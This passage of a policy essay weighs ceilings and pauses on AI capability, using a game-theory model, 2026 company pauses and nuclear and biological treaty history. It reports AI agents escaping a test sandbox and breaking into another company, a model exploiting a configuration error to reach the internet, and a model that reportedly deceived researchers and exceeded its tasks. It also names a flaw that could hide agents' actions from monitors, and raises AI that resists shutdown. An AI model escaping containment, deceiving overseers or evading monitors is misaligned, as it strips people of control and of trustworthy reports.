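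But A could wait until the last six months of the agreement, when it would gain by cheating even if B noticed after three months, because A would have so little left to lose. B can work this out too. If both expect the agreement to collapse after 18 months, they have the same reason to cheat in the six months before that, and so on back to the start. A fixed end date therefore weakens an agreement well before the date arrives.

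In the game so far, passing the ceiling benefits whoever does it. Suppose instead that it creates a risk of disaster, which lowers both developers' payoffs by an average of 3 a month no matter which of them passes it. Exceeding the ceiling alone now brings A only 2, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B is already above the ceiling, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by following. A's best choice is therefore to do whatever it expects B to do. In this version the developers need reassurance more than punishment, and inspectors who let each see what the other is doing might be enough.

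The company leaders' statements fit the second version better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to believe that everyone should slow down, so only verification can distinguish it from a sincere one.

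A ceiling is also harder to hold when more developers have to keep to it. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping to the ceiling for a year, independently of the others, the chance that two developers both do so is 81 percent. With eight developers, the chance that all of them do so falls to 43 percent.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, it would not pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, so it no longer promises to accept the payoff of 0 in the corner of the game's table.

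Several pauses followed all the same. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

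| Start (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two weeks | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | It kept releasing new models |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
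| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A review is due in January |

None of these pauses set a ceiling on capability. A ceiling would have required OpenAI to withhold any model that exceeded it, however well the model behaved. OpenAI stopped training to repair its security, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. Less than two months later, OpenAI released a successor, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work.

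Each company also decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its repaired systems and closed the escape routes they found. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

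The pauses show that a company can stop a training run within days when it wants to. The US government has also forced companies to hold back models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the government could probably enforce a ceiling on American companies.

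### How much time a lead can buy

Anthropic's six-week delay is the only one of these pauses that a company planned in advance and didn't blame on an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remarks and also notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

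A leader that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. If a company 12 months ahead stops, its rivals catch up after 12 months. If it works at half speed, they need 24 months to catch up, but the company makes 12 months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the best model in the world ends up 12 months behind where it would have been.

The lead over open models, whose weights anyone can download, is even shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If every closed developer had stopped that month and open developers had continued at the same pace, an open model as strong as the best closed one would have appeared around September, followed by stronger ones. Nobody could then have restored the ceiling by recalling the downloaded copies.

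But the others might slow down. Distillation would stop helping them once they caught up with the leaders, and chip shortages could slow them. If the leaders stop and the others continue at some fraction of their old speed, the time until they catch up is the lead divided by that fraction.

| Lead when the leaders stop | Others keep their pace | Others at half speed | Others at a quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
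| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. The middle of this table allows about that much time. To get two years from a twelve-month lead, the leaders would have to halve everyone else's speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

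Those measures could make it harder to reach the agreement he also wants with China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A government that reads the proposal this way has good reason to build its own chips and distrust any limit the leaders suggest. Chip controls may therefore lengthen a pause by the leaders but make it less likely to become a common ceiling.

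### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. In terms of the game, they were asking for inspectors and penalties and leaving the decision about a ceiling for later.

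Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

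The first step is the one that matters for verification, and the companies have partly taken it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the evaluators still don't have everything an employee would, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Inspectors checking a ceiling would face the same difficulty, since the methods they most need to see are the ones a competitor would most like to learn.

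On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it leaves F close to zero. Outside auditors could raise p if they are allowed to publish what they find.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a law, though he still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These thresholds would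 act as a movable ceiling, much like Carlsmith's sweet spot, but Amodei proposes no values for them.

The waiting period alone would not work as a ceiling. In the growth model with r = 2 and a first doubling that takes twelve months, the fifth doubling takes three months. A rule that no doubling may take less than 90 days would have almost no effect until capability had risen 32-fold. After that it would prevent runaway growth, which is its purpose. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that this is much shorter than the period Amodei wants the law to require.

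Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei that his plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to shape the rules in their own favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think the plan is too weak. Their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026), which makes it the closest of these proposals to a lasting ceiling.

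Any such bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. In November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He added that the technology had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

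*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits capability, but shared testing methods would still be useful for a ceiling, because two governments can't enforce a limit that they measure differently.

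### Two older agreements

Governments have kept dangerous technologies within limits before, with mixed results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, nine years after the United Nations General Assembly called for such an agreement. It allows five members to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members' nuclear material stays in civilian use. They can do this partly because a bomb needs a measurable amount of material. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one.

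India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since 1970, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Israel probably had them before then. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped to slow the spread for more than half a century, although American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from trying.

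Nuclear inspection has failed in two ways. Iraq hid a weapons programme, part of it at a site inspectors visited regularly, and they discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the plutonium accounts did not add up, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments threatened, bargained and imposed sanctions, but North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb. In the game's terms, the chance of detection (p) was high enough, but the penalty (F) was too low to deter it.

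The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official custodians, and it was enlarging a secret weapons programme as the convention took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines.

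In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Other governments got clear evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union, one of the most important members of the Biological Weapons Convention, had been violating it since it took effect in 1975, and the other members took about 14 years to find out.

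These cases suggest that inspections matter a great deal but are not enough without a penalty that a determined government fears. Four new nuclear powers emerged in 55 years, which gives a very rough hazard rate of one every 14 years. If a ceiling on AI were breached at that rate, it would have about a 48 percent chance of going ten years without a breach and an 11 percent chance of going thirty.

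### Why AI may be harder, and where it is easier

The nuclear treaty survived each of those breaches because one country's bomb doesn't give anybody else a bomb. A single breach of an AI ceiling could do far more damage if someone published the weights. Even a breach that stayed secret could be decisive if the system became able to resist shutdown. An AI ceiling would therefore have to be breached much less often than the nuclear treaty has been, or each breach would have to be found and reversed early.

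An agreement to cap AI capability would also cost its members more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The treaty offers countries help with nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb, and a reactor works just as well in a country without weapons. AI's benefits cannot be separated as cleanly from the capability being given up, because an AI above the ceiling would often be a better product than one below it. A company that kept to the limit would lose sales to one that didn't, a problem that did not arise when countries gave up biological weapons such as anthrax. The loss would be smaller if Aguirre is right that people mostly need tools.

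Inspectors would have an advantage over biological weapons inspectors because training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips. A laboratory that grows bacteria for a weapon can be small and look very much like one that grows them for a vaccine. In this respect AI is more like plutonium, but the computation needed for a given level of AI falls every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far less since 1945. Inspectors would also have to go inside data centres, because one that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that trains a weather model.

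Time may be the largest difference. The Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before anybody exposed it, and the nuclear treaty took nine years to arrange. Open models are four months behind, so an inspection system that took a year to find a violation would be far too late. If the United States and China also took nine years to agree on a ceiling, it would apply to systems many generations beyond those of 2026. The American companies' lead is therefore more useful than its length suggests, because governments could use even six months of delay to set up inspections that would outlast the delay.

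### What a temporary hold needs

People who ask for time should say what they will do with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now wants to use the time for alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of this detail is available for Anthropic's own delay. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, that more than a hundred others will join them, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Outsiders can check staffing, but they can't easily tell whether the 18,000 problems included the important ones, or how many remain.

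A government would need a similar plan for a longer hold. It might spend the first year setting up inspections and the second testing whether monitors catch AI systems that researchers have trained to cheat. Without such a plan, companies will probably spend the time preparing their next training run, and capability will jump when the hold ends.

The people running a ceiling also need to agree in advance which signs would show that it is failing. One that anybody can measure is a narrowing gap between the best open models and the ceiling. Others include large chip orders with no declared purpose, evaluators losing access, and a company rewriting its own limit as its models approach it. Each sign needs a planned response. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk were a clear warning, but no inspector had the right to enter the laboratory, and the programme continued for more than a decade.

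Deciding when a temporary ceiling should end is harder. A fixed date invites cheating in the final months, as in the game, and the ceiling would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem. Goertzel's renewable 200-year term has this weakness. A testable condition works better than a date. For example, the ceiling could rise one step when outside evaluators, using tests the developers haven't seen, find that existing safeguards control systems one step above it. Those tests require systems above the ceiling, so the agreement would have to allow a few in closed facilities under joint inspection.

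Those facilities would be the most tempting places to cheat. The agreement also has to specify what happens when the evaluators disagree. If the ceiling lapses unless everyone renews it, a single government can end it by refusing to vote. If it stays until everyone agrees to lift it, a single government can keep it forever, perhaps because it is behind and wants time to catch up. For a hold of a few years, the second rule is safer because members can still correct a ceiling that stays too long, but may be unable to restore one they lifted too soon.
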